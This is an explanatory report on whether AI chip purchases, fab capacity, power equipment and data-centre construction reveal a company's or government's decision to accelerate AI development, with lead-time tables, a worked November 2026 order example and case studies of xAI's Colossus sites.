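# Whether hardware purchases and data-centre construction reveal a decision to accelerate AI development

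## From a decision to accelerate to working chips

Companies and governments train and run large AI models on specialised processors, which they install by the thousand in purpose-built data centres. The biggest installations hold more than 100,000 processors, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 AI supercomputers. Processors, buildings and grid connections take months or years to obtain, so anyone who decides to speed up AI development may have to start buying and building long before the faster work begins. Suppliers, local officials and satellite operators may therefore have evidence of the change before a new model appears.

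Forecasters follow this evidence because a half-built data centre gives some warning of the models that will be trained there. The research institute Epoch AI catalogues large AI data centres and adds a planned site only once construction has started. According to its *Methodology*, this still gives a view two to three years ahead.

Governments track hardware purchases and data-centre construction because they fear that a rival will pull ahead. When President Trump refused calls for a pause in September 2026, his former AI adviser David Sacks defended him by arguing that stopping "would hand the frontier to China" (Financial Express, *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'*, 2026). Two weeks later Trump announced a task force to keep the United States in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Sacks's argument depends on what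 China would do if America stopped, and Chinese purchases and construction are among the few kinds of evidence that could support or undermine it.

The same evidence would matter if governments agreed to slow down. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping such an agreement. They assumed that a state determined to cheat would have plenty of money and skill.

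### What counts as accelerating

An *acceleration decision* is a choice by a company or government to develop more capable AI faster than it had planned. Outsiders find it hard to tell when one has been made, because the field was already growing very quickly. *Compute* is the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models, and the amount used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold each year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A developer with 100,000 chips that planned to keep pace with that trend, using chips of constant quality, would need about 410,000 after one year and about 1.7 million after two. Even an order for 300,000 more chips would therefore be consistent with its existing plan, while an order that brought its total to 1.7 million a year early would reveal a decision to accelerate.

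Outsiders rarely know a firm's plan, so they compare its purchases with the trend instead. This comparison can mislead them. A firm that is behind and decides to catch up may accelerate well beyond its own plan and still look average, while a firm that always meant to outgrow its rivals will look as if it has newly decided to accelerate.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, used the trend as their baseline for assessing a hypothetical American national programme. They supposed that the government would pool private compute and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo moon programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year in today's economy. They estimated that by the end of 2027 such a programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. That is about 10,000 times the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about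 two years ahead of the trend. They assumed ample money and political support, and acknowledged that test runs and price rises could slow the programme, so two years is probably an overestimate.

When they extrapolated Nvidia's sales of AI hardware to American customers, they arrived at around $230 billion a year, nearly the same sum. If a programme on Apollo's scale took over orders that companies would have placed anyway, it might add little to the country's total chip purchases, and anyone watching for it would need to look at who held the chips.

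### Three ways to go faster

A developer can act on a decision to accelerate by buying more hardware, moving existing hardware to research, or improving its methods and staff. Only buying must show up in procurement records. If the developer rents extra chips, someone still has to buy them, but the purchase is recorded in another firm's accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given site is often secret.

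*Reallocation*, which means moving compute from one use, such as serving customers, to another, such as research, can have a large effect. Berg and Ho estimated that putting existing American compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and that this alone would bring progress forward by about a year.

Better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Scher and Thiergart relied on a 2024 estimate that training becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 high-end chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 two years later. A developer can use a new training method in its next run without building anything first. However, the estimate describes the field's ordinary progress and does not show how much a developer could raise the rate by deciding to hurry. A hiring drive may leave traces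 in job advertisements or departures from rival firms, but it will not show up in purchasing records.

### Chips and megawatts

An *AI chip* is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit), a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. These chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. To convert a site's chips, Epoch AI divides their combined peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rating of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The result measures peak capacity, not how much the chips are actually used. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

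*IT power* is the electricity available to a data centre's computers, leaving out cooling and other overheads. One conversion is worth remembering: 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). It follows from the server that holds them, which contains eight chips and requires 10,200 watts, the figure that Berg and Ho used:

100,000 chips ÷ 8 chips per server × 10.2 kW per server = 127,500 kW, or about 130 MW

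The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* starts from 700 watts for each H100, multiplies by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and gives the same answer. The 130 MW covers only the servers. Epoch AI estimates that network switches and other equipment between servers add roughly 14 per cent, which brings the IT power to about 145 MW. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise the total for the facility to roughly 175 to 205 MW, depending on how efficiently the owner runs it. Press reports often give a site's megawatts without specifying whether the figure covers the servers, all the IT equipment or the whole facility.

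The conversion from power to compute also depends on the chip. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than any other AI data centre known to Epoch AI, and compute equivalent to 818,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on only 946 MW. It needs about 85 MW for every 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 127 MW at New Carlisle. An analyst who knew a site's exact power but guessed wrongly about its chips could misjudge its compute by half.

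### From the budget to the first training run

Procurement has about eight stages, and developers overlap them freely, sometimes ordering chips before they have a building to put them in.

Executives at a listed company first raise their planned *capital expenditure*, the spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment, and usually tell investors. In an open government programme, the first trace is an appropriation. The developer then orders chips, often through a *purchase commitment*, a binding promise to buy goods that the supplier has not yet delivered. Listed buyers disclose these commitments in their accounts, generally as totals that combine many kinds of goods.

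The developer also needs a site and a power contract. It buys or leases land, may negotiate a tax agreement with the local government, and applies to join the *interconnection queue*, the list of requests to connect new power plants or large users to the grid. Land registries, tax agreements and grid operators' announcements record some of these steps.

Permits are often the most informative documents. An American data centre normally keeps diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because generators pollute, the operator must apply for an air-quality permit. Epoch AI gets the number and capacity of the generators from these applications, and often the blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

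Once construction begins, satellite images show cleared land, then roofs, then cooling units, rows of generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show the land and roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit, which is how Epoch AI estimates IT power, requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Work can stop partway, as it did when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A permit or a cleared field is therefore evidence of a plan but does not guarantee a finished building.

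Chip deliveries appear in the supplier's sales and, if the chips cross a border, in trade records. Epoch AI assumes that about three months pass between a chip's sale and its deployment. During installation, the site begins to draw power and give off heat, and a drone with a thermal camera can detect the heat.

The first training run is the hardest stage to observe, because developers use the same kind of data centre to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell these activities apart by outward measures such as power consumption if a state wanted to disguise them, though easier if inspectors got temporary access to the code.

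Capability, activity and intent therefore require different evidence. Buildings and delivered chips are evidence of capability, or what the owner could do. Power use and computing records are evidence of activity, or what the owner is doing now. Evidence of intent, or what the owner is trying to achieve, comes mostly from the budget stage and the arguments before it, where outsiders have the least access unless the owner shares information.

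### Who decides and who watches

Some owners choose to disclose their plans. An open government programme has to state its purpose and seek funding publicly, even if it later classifies some of its work. A listed company must publish accounts and obtain permits, but it can keep what it trains and when private. A *covert programme*, whose owner tries to hide its existence or scale, has reason to disguise every stage from the budget onwards.

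The best-known proposal for an open programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024), issued that November, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top priority under a system that requires suppliers to fill government orders ahead of others. Only Congress could decide whether to adopt the proposal, and an observer could have read about it long before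 the first contract.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued against the Manhattan Project model because a secret, military and centralised project would feed public suspicion at home and a race with China. They preferred a civilian effort like Apollo. A government following Apollo would announce what it was doing, while one that closely copied the Manhattan Project would leave outsiders with little evidence except physical and commercial traces.

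Declarations also need careful reading. In November 2025 President Trump launched a programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). Its main purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. Trump gave the energy secretary 90 days to identify computing already available from federal laboratories, cloud services and industry partners, so the programme began by reallocating existing resources. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that eight months later federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects. The order does speak of accelerating AI development, but it mostly speeds up the use of AI in laboratories, so it only partly fits the definition of an acceleration decision.

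Observers differ as much as owners do, because they have different sources. The public has news reports, company filings, online permit databases and free satellite images. Researchers who use commercial data can also buy sharper images, commission new ones and subscribe to industry databases. Intelligence services have informants, intercepted communications and their own satellites. Commercial data leave large gaps even where owners make little effort to hide. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

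Buildings are even weaker evidence when a state is hiding its programme. Scher and Thiergart considered it likely that a state could conceal clusters of 5,000 chips each, provided it could get the chips, and link them over long distances for one large training run. They recommended tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Finding no new building is therefore weaker evidence against a covert state programme than against a company's decision to accelerate. Analysts can express the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding nothing if the programme exists divided by the probability of finding nothing if it does not.

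## How long chips take to make

Scher and Thiergart's advice to track chips from the factory is practical because very few factories can make them. Nvidia and its rivals design AI chips and pay other firms to manufacture them. According to Epoch AI, analysts often estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the world's capacity for advanced processors. TSMC also does nearly all the *advanced packaging*, which joins processor and memory into one working AI chip. Three firms make the *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea took 58 per cent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and the American firm Micron took 21 per cent each, according to *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026).

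A buyer who suddenly wants many more chips has to order them from this small group, directly or through a designer such as Nvidia. How soon the chips arrive depends on whether the suppliers have spare capacity. Making a chip in an existing factory takes months, while building another factory and bringing it to full output takes years.

### From wafer to server

Production begins with a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon on which TSMC builds circuits layer by layer. One wafer yields dozens of usable AI processors. Manufacturers name each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading AI chips of 2024 and 2025 used the 5 nm and 3 nm generations.

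Processing an advanced wafer takes three to five months, by the industry's usual rule of thumb. TSMC's accounts are consistent with this. At the end of September 2026, its inventory was worth 82 days of sales at cost, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October earnings call. Much of a chip manufacturer's inventory is unfinished wafers, valued at less than their final cost, so processing probably takes longer than 82 days. This is only a rough check, because the figure covers all of TSMC's products.

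Testing the finished wafer and cutting it into separate processors takes another one to four weeks. In the next step, packaging, TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) method places the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The memory makers have to produce and stack their own chips before this step can start, so a late delivery of HBM holds up processors that are otherwise ready. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

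Epoch AI has put these steps on one timeline to work out when each chip used up scarce components. It assumes that TSMC finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the completed chip, with a range of eight to 14 weeks, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The real times vary between chips and from quarter to quarter.

Server makers then mount the chips on boards and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Epoch AI allows three months between a chip's sale and its deployment, which has to cover this work as well as shipping and installation. Adding four months for the wafer and ten weeks for testing and packaging gives a total of a little over nine months from blank wafer to working server.

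A buyer can skip most of that wait if the seller has chips in stock. In January 2026 Nvidia held inventory that had cost $21.4 billion to buy or make, including $8.8 billion of finished products and another $8.8 billion of partly made ones. Not all of this was AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about 70 per cent of the partly made chips had reached packaging, and so were within about two months of completion.

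Reuters reported that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once the US government approved the exports. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, so the stock was equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, nearly as much computing power as Amazon's whole New Carlisle site. Chinese companies could have received the chips within weeks of an approval, and an analyst who followed only current factory output would have had no warning.

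### New factories

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in April that a chip factory, or *fab*, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A new generation of technology takes longer. Wei said that developing the process TSMC plans to introduce in 2028, building the capacity and ramping it up would take five to seven years, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The shorter timeline would matter more to a developer in a hurry, because TSMC can add capacity for processes it already runs.

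The timing varies among the plants now planned or under construction. The TSMC dates below come from the company's 2026 earnings calls. The SK Hynix and Micron dates come from The Korea Times and from Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

| Plant | Product | Stage reached or planned | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm wafers | Announced by April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
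| TSMC, Tainan, a further fab | 3 nm wafers | Announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3 nm wafers | Building complete by January 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Japan, second fab | 3 nm wafers | Construction under way by January 2026 | 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju, South Korea | HBM packaging and testing | Construction due to start April 2026 | Building complete by end of 2027 |
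| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Cleanroom due second half of 2028 | Third quarter of 2029 |
| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | HBM | Planned as of March 2026 | 2028 at the earliest |

TSMC expects the further Tainan fab to start volume production 14 to 20 months after announcing it, much sooner than Wei's rule would suggest. Work probably began before the announcement, since the company may already have had the land or part of the building ready. Even so, Tainan is much faster than Arizona, where TSMC had finished the shell of its second fab by January but still needs at least 18 months from then to install the machines and start production (TSMC, 2026). It was also applying for permits for a fourth Arizona fab and its first packaging plant in the state.

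SK Hynix's schedule for its packaging plant is also longer in the United States than in South Korea. The company allowed about 20 months to build the plant at Cheongju. In Indiana, more than four and a half years will pass between the American government's final approval of subsidies in December 2024 and volume production. The two projects are not strictly comparable, since a completed building is an earlier milestone than volume production and the Indiana site includes a research centre. Together with the TSMC dates, though, they suggest a longer gap between announcement and output in the United States than in East Asia.

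In China, the construction of a fab is a poorer guide to when it will produce advanced chips. American and allied export controls keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. A Chinese company could finish a fab quickly but, without enough equipment, still wait a long time to make advanced chips there in quantity.

Packaging capacity has grown much faster than fab capacity. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS packaging output at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected by the end of 2026. Memory wafer capacity takes much longer to add. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that securing additional wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware). In June he promised to double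 the company's memory wafer capacity within five years (James, 2026, *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*). A packaging shortage may therefore ease within a year or so, while a shortage of memory wafers could outlast several generations of AI models.

### Who gets the chips when factories are full

The scarcest component has changed several times since 2024. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and HBM became the scarcest component in 2025. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out of HBM, and Epoch AI reported that the industry expected the bottleneck to last through 2027.

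Processor wafers were easier to get than packaging or memory, because AI companies could outbid the phone and computer makers that used most of them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. Wafers appear to have become harder to get since. In January 2026 cloud companies told C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. By July he was saying that packaging was again so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

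Memory makers expect the longest shortage. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August that he expected it to last through the end of 2030, and the company repeated the forecast in late October (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). SK Hynix benefits when customers fear running short, so its long-term contracts are better evidence than its forecast. They already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, 2026, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*), but they are for memory in general and do not show how much HBM remains for a new buyer.

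When every production line is full, one customer can get more chips only if another gets fewer. Suppose a packaging line completes 100,000 AI chips a month, 40,000 for one developer and 60,000 for its competitors. If the developer secures 60,000, its competitors get 40,000 and the total stays the same. An analyst who sees only the monthly total would miss the change. The supplier would see it immediately, and the competitors would notice their late deliveries, though they might not know who had received the chips instead.

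Suppliers consider more than price when deciding whom to supply. Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers, and in July that it was working with them to allocate wafers between different kinds of processor. This may slow a developer that tries to get chips ahead of other customers. A government could override the supplier's preferences with a priority order.

A disappointed buyer also cannot easily move its design to another manufacturer. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips too, but Wei estimated in January that a customer needs two to three years to prepare a design for a new process and another one to two years to ramp up production. He has an interest in making it sound hard to leave TSMC, but a developer still could not complete the design work in a few months.

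The supply of AI chips can grow somewhat even in a shortage. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers, and memory makers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM. This leaves less capacity for other products. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Gartner forecast in February 2026 that the combined price of ordinary memory and solid-state drives would rise 130 per cent by the end of the year and that PC shipments would fall 10.4 per cent. The conversions raise the output of AI chips only if the extra processors, memory and packaging become available together.

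World output is also rising because of factories that companies approved years ago, so "flat" means that a new order leaves output on the path set by earlier investment. If total chip sales grow in 2027, much of the growth will come from decisions made well before then, and an analyst who attributed it to an event in late 2026 would probably be wrong.

Orders are harder to interpret when chips are scarce. Wei believes each customer tries to tell him the truth about its needs, but in July he said that "all the truth together is not a truth". Customers are ambitious, and their forecasts add up to more than he thinks the market will need. A customer that expects to receive only part of its order also has a reason to ask for more. A customer may therefore place a large order during a shortage because it fears getting too few chips, without any plan to develop AI faster.

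TSMC tries to correct for this by checking where its chips will go. Wei said in July that the company looks at the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings and server racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own staff to check construction and electricity supply at American sites, according to 张. It also knows its customers' product plans several years ahead. Few outside observers have information this good on both orders and buildings.

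The public gets much vaguer information. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion in July and left it there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The increase is good evidence that TSMC expects demand to stay strong for years, but it does not show which customers are responsible.

A buyer's offer to pay for new capacity would be more informative. Epoch AI noted in May that major customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix and the lithography machines to equip them. A company that pays for a line years before it opens must expect to need a lot of memory, but it could still be securing that memory for a plan it made long ago.

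### An order placed in November 2026

Suppose a company had planned to buy 100,000 H100-equivalents over the coming year, but decides on 1 November 2026 to buy 200,000 instead. It signs the extra order by mid-November. The dates below assume four months to process the wafers, ten weeks from finished wafer to sale, and three months to get the chips working.

| Event | With spare capacity | Without spare capacity |
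|---|---|---|
| The supplier receives the order | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| The buyer receives the extra chips | May 2027 | December 2026 if the seller diverts finished chips, otherwise January 2027 or later |
| The extra chips start work | August 2027 | March 2027 at the earliest |
| World output rises because of the order | May 2027 | About May 2029 if it requires a new fab, late 2030 or after if it requires new memory wafer capacity |

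If TSMC has spare capacity, it starts the additional wafers in mid-November, finishes them in mid-March and completes packaging by late May. Delivery could come anywhere between April and July if wafer processing takes three to five months and the later steps take eight to 14 weeks. The buyer's extra chips and the increase in world output appear at the same time.

When there is no spare capacity, the delivery date depends on what the seller is willing to divert from other customers. Finished chips could arrive in December, and processors that still need packaging could arrive in late January. If the seller gives the buyer another customer's place in the wafer queue, the chips arrive in May. If the seller diverts nothing, the buyer has to wait for the plants due to open in 2027 and 2028, and other customers may already have reserved much of those plants' output.

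World output takes far longer to respond. If the order led TSMC to decide in November 2026 to build another fab, the fab would be ready in November 2028 at the earliest, by Wei's minimum of two years, and the first finished chips would follow in about May 2029. If TSMC matched the pace of the latest Tainan project, those chips could arrive in the second half of 2028. If memory wafers were the limit, output would not rise until November 2030 or later, by Chey's estimate of at least four years, unless memory makers converted more of their existing lines. TSMC would be unlikely to build a fab for one order of this size, so the order might never raise world output.

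Someone who watched only total chip sales might therefore see no response for two years or more after a real decision to accelerate. Even with spare capacity, an additional 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1 per cent of the world's stock in January 2026 and would be hard to pick out. The supplier sees the order much sooner, in November, and the public can see signs of it if the buyer later reports a larger purchase commitment. The chips will start work on the dates given only if a building with enough electricity is ready when the servers arrive.

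## How long power and buildings take

If the extra 100,000 chips in that example were H100s, they would need a site with 175 to 205 MW of electricity. If the factory had spare capacity, the chips could be working in a little over nine months. An American developer starting with an empty field would usually wait at least twice as long for the building, and possibly several more years for the power.

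### Lead times in late 2026

The construction times below come from an article by Financial Times reporters Olcott and Wu (2026), which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Their figure of 12 to 18 months is for Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap land and surplus electricity, not for China as a whole. The transformer and circuit-breaker figures come from National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*, ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026) and Reuters' *US power companies scramble to secure equipment as surging data center demand* (2026). The turbine dates come from MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The grid infrastructure estimate, which is the roughest, comes from Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026).

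| Item | Lead time | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| New data-centre building, United States | 18–24 months | October 2026 |
| New data-centre building, Ulanqab | 12–18 months | October 2026 |
| Large power transformer, United States | 128 weeks on average, up to four years for high-capacity units | Mid-2025 and May 2026 |
| Transformer that connects a power plant to the grid | More than 160 weeks | Early 2026 |
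| High-voltage circuit breaker | 125 weeks | Second half of 2025 |
| Large gas turbine from GE Vernova | Delivery in 2030–32 | Late 2026 |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years | August 2026 |

Most of the wait for a transformer is time spent queuing for a production slot. Manufacturers need only three to six months to make one, according to CNews, a Russian outlet summarising the Financial Times. A buyer can therefore get one sooner than average, much as a chip buyer can persuade a supplier to divert another customer's order. Reuters found that some utilities and developers pay upfront for earlier slots, and that foreign manufacturers usually quote shorter waits than American ones.

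Gas turbines are even harder to get at short notice. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had 116 GW of turbines under contract in July 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). That is nearly six years' output at its current capacity of 20 GW a year. EUCI reports that the company plans to raise capacity to 30 GW a year by 2030. The backlog is a poor guide to AI plans, because data-centre operators make up only about a fifth of the company's gas-turbine customers (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*).

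A single large order can be far more revealing. GE Vernova has a contract to supply SoftBank, the Japanese investor, with almost 8 GW of equipment for one site in Ohio. It has already collected more than half the price, although MarketBeat reports that shipments will not increase much until 2028 and 2029. Paying so much years before the plant can generate power is better evidence of a serious plan than a press release.

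Reviving an old power plant can also take years. When Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy electricity from a retired reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner, Constellation, expected to restart it in 2028.

Permits take less time than power equipment. The Clean Air Act gives American regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application from a major new source of pollution. Smaller projects can get permits faster. The health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, took about six months in 2025 to approve 15 gas turbines for a data centre. Cooling equipment also seems to be available within months, since that data centre's developer had 119 large chillers in place at its next site less than six months after buying the building.

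### Which step sets the total

A developer can order transformers, chips and chillers while regulators consider its permits, but it must wait until the building has a roof to install servers, and until the power is connected to run them. The total time therefore depends on the longest sequence of steps that must be done one after another.

If the decision is again made on 1 November 2026, and finding a site and getting permits takes three to 12 months, a building with an ordinary American construction time would be ready between August 2028 and November 2029. The three to 12 months is an assumption, and a developer that already owned a site with permits could skip most of it. A large transformer ordered on the day of the decision would arrive in April 2029 if the wait was average. The chips could be ready in August 2027, at least a year before the building.

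A grid upgrade could delay the site much further. According to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), Amazon used to sign up with utilities that had spare network capacity, but almost any large new user now requires an upgrade. McEntush works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. By Mercer's minimum of five years, new grid infrastructure begun in November 2026 would be ready in November 2031 at the earliest.

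American companies nevertheless open large sites within two or three years of choosing them, partly because they or their suppliers order power equipment in advance. Reuters found that Roseville Electric, a Californian utility, buys transformers for projects it expects five years later. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with their electricity. An analyst who saw Chevron's order would have learned about a power project well before there was a deal with an AI developer, and possibly before Microsoft had decided anything.

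Developers can also generate power on site until the grid is ready. At Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides computing for OpenAI, the construction company Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant to supplement a limited grid supply. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that the first 1.2 GW of the campus runs on both gas and grid power. Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings by September 2026, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, took this approach further in Memphis.

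### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, inside a disused Electrolux appliance factory. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June 2024, and Musk said that training had begun on 22 July. In early September he said that the full cluster of 100,000 H100s had come online, 122 days after the work started. According to Nvidia, only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first server rack and the first training. xAI says it then needed another 92 days to double the number of chips to 200,000.

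The factory saved xAI the time needed to build foundations, walls and a roof, but it did not have enough electricity. The local utility could supply only about 8 MW at first, enough to run the servers for roughly 6,000 H100s. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and, by Musk's account, rented about a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's electricity, did not approve 150 MW for the site until November 2024, months after the cluster started running.

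The turbines also let xAI start training before it had a permit for them. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, counted as many as 35 at the site and argued that xAI was running them illegally. County officials had treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit. They approved 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after training began.

xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis in March 2025 to house Colossus 2, and put turbines on the site of a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi. By 22 August, 168 days after the purchase, it had installed about 200 MW of cooling, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That was enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to reach the same stage at Abilene.

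Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was operating. By September, about 18 months after xAI bought the warehouse, Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 946 MW. xAI installed the first 200 MW exceptionally quickly, but it took about as long to approach a gigawatt as an American developer usually takes to complete a new building.

The two projects greatly reduce the warning an outsider can expect from construction. Someone who noticed the work at Colossus 1 on its first day would have had about four months before the full cluster was running. The public had less than seven weeks between the announcement and the start of training. Nvidia had more warning, because it had to supply 100,000 chips, and making a chip to order takes more than twice as long as the whole conversion did. When a developer can reuse a building and bring its own power, chip orders may give earlier warning than construction.

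Few companies could repeat this easily, because they would need a suitable building, a gas supply, turbines available to buy or rent, and local officials who tolerate the pollution. But a government that wanted a 100,000-chip site quickly could requisition a factory and generators and exempt itself from permits. In that case, it is more sensible to assume four months than 18 to 24.

### Requests for power that nobody will use

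The interconnection queue can provide earlier evidence than construction, because developers apply for power before they build. But the queue includes far more capacity than they will build. A developer that wants one campus often applies at several sites or to several utilities and keeps whichever offer brings power soonest. Speculators also apply, hoping to sell land that has a grid connection.

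In Texas, the queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, according to McEntush, and about 90 per cent of it was for data centres. The state grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. The power requested for data centres would be enough to run more than 200 million H100s, which together would have over ten times the world's total AI compute in January.

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, sorted the requests in September. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

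| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Placed conditionally in the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Placed in a second tier for further study | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from the first group study | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The three groups add up to 496.5 GW, slightly more than the summer total, so the two counts probably cover different sets of requests. Only about 13 per cent of the power was in the top tier. An excluded project may still have been real, since its developer could have applied too late or lacked a document.

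The pattern is similar nationwide. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports that developers have requested 1,066 GW for American data centres, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving about 28 per cent of it. After Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began to require financial guarantees from data-centre customers, the demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW within months. The 18 GW already excluded the weakest requests, so the fall suggests that even a utility's own list of likely projects can be much too long.

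Applying for a grid connection costs a developer little, so a developer would often apply whether or not it had decided to accelerate. A large deposit or a long contract is stronger evidence. Ohio now requires big customers to commit to 12-year contracts before a utility invests in new equipment for them, and Google was the first to accept, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). A Texas law passed in 2025 requires applicants to prove that they control a site, to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. If the total queue shrinks as a result, it will be because developers have stopped filing cheap applications, and they may be building as much as before.

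### Chips that wait for power

Companies sometimes have chips but nowhere to run them. In a podcast interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was short of "warm shells" (finished buildings with power already connected), not chips. He said he might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

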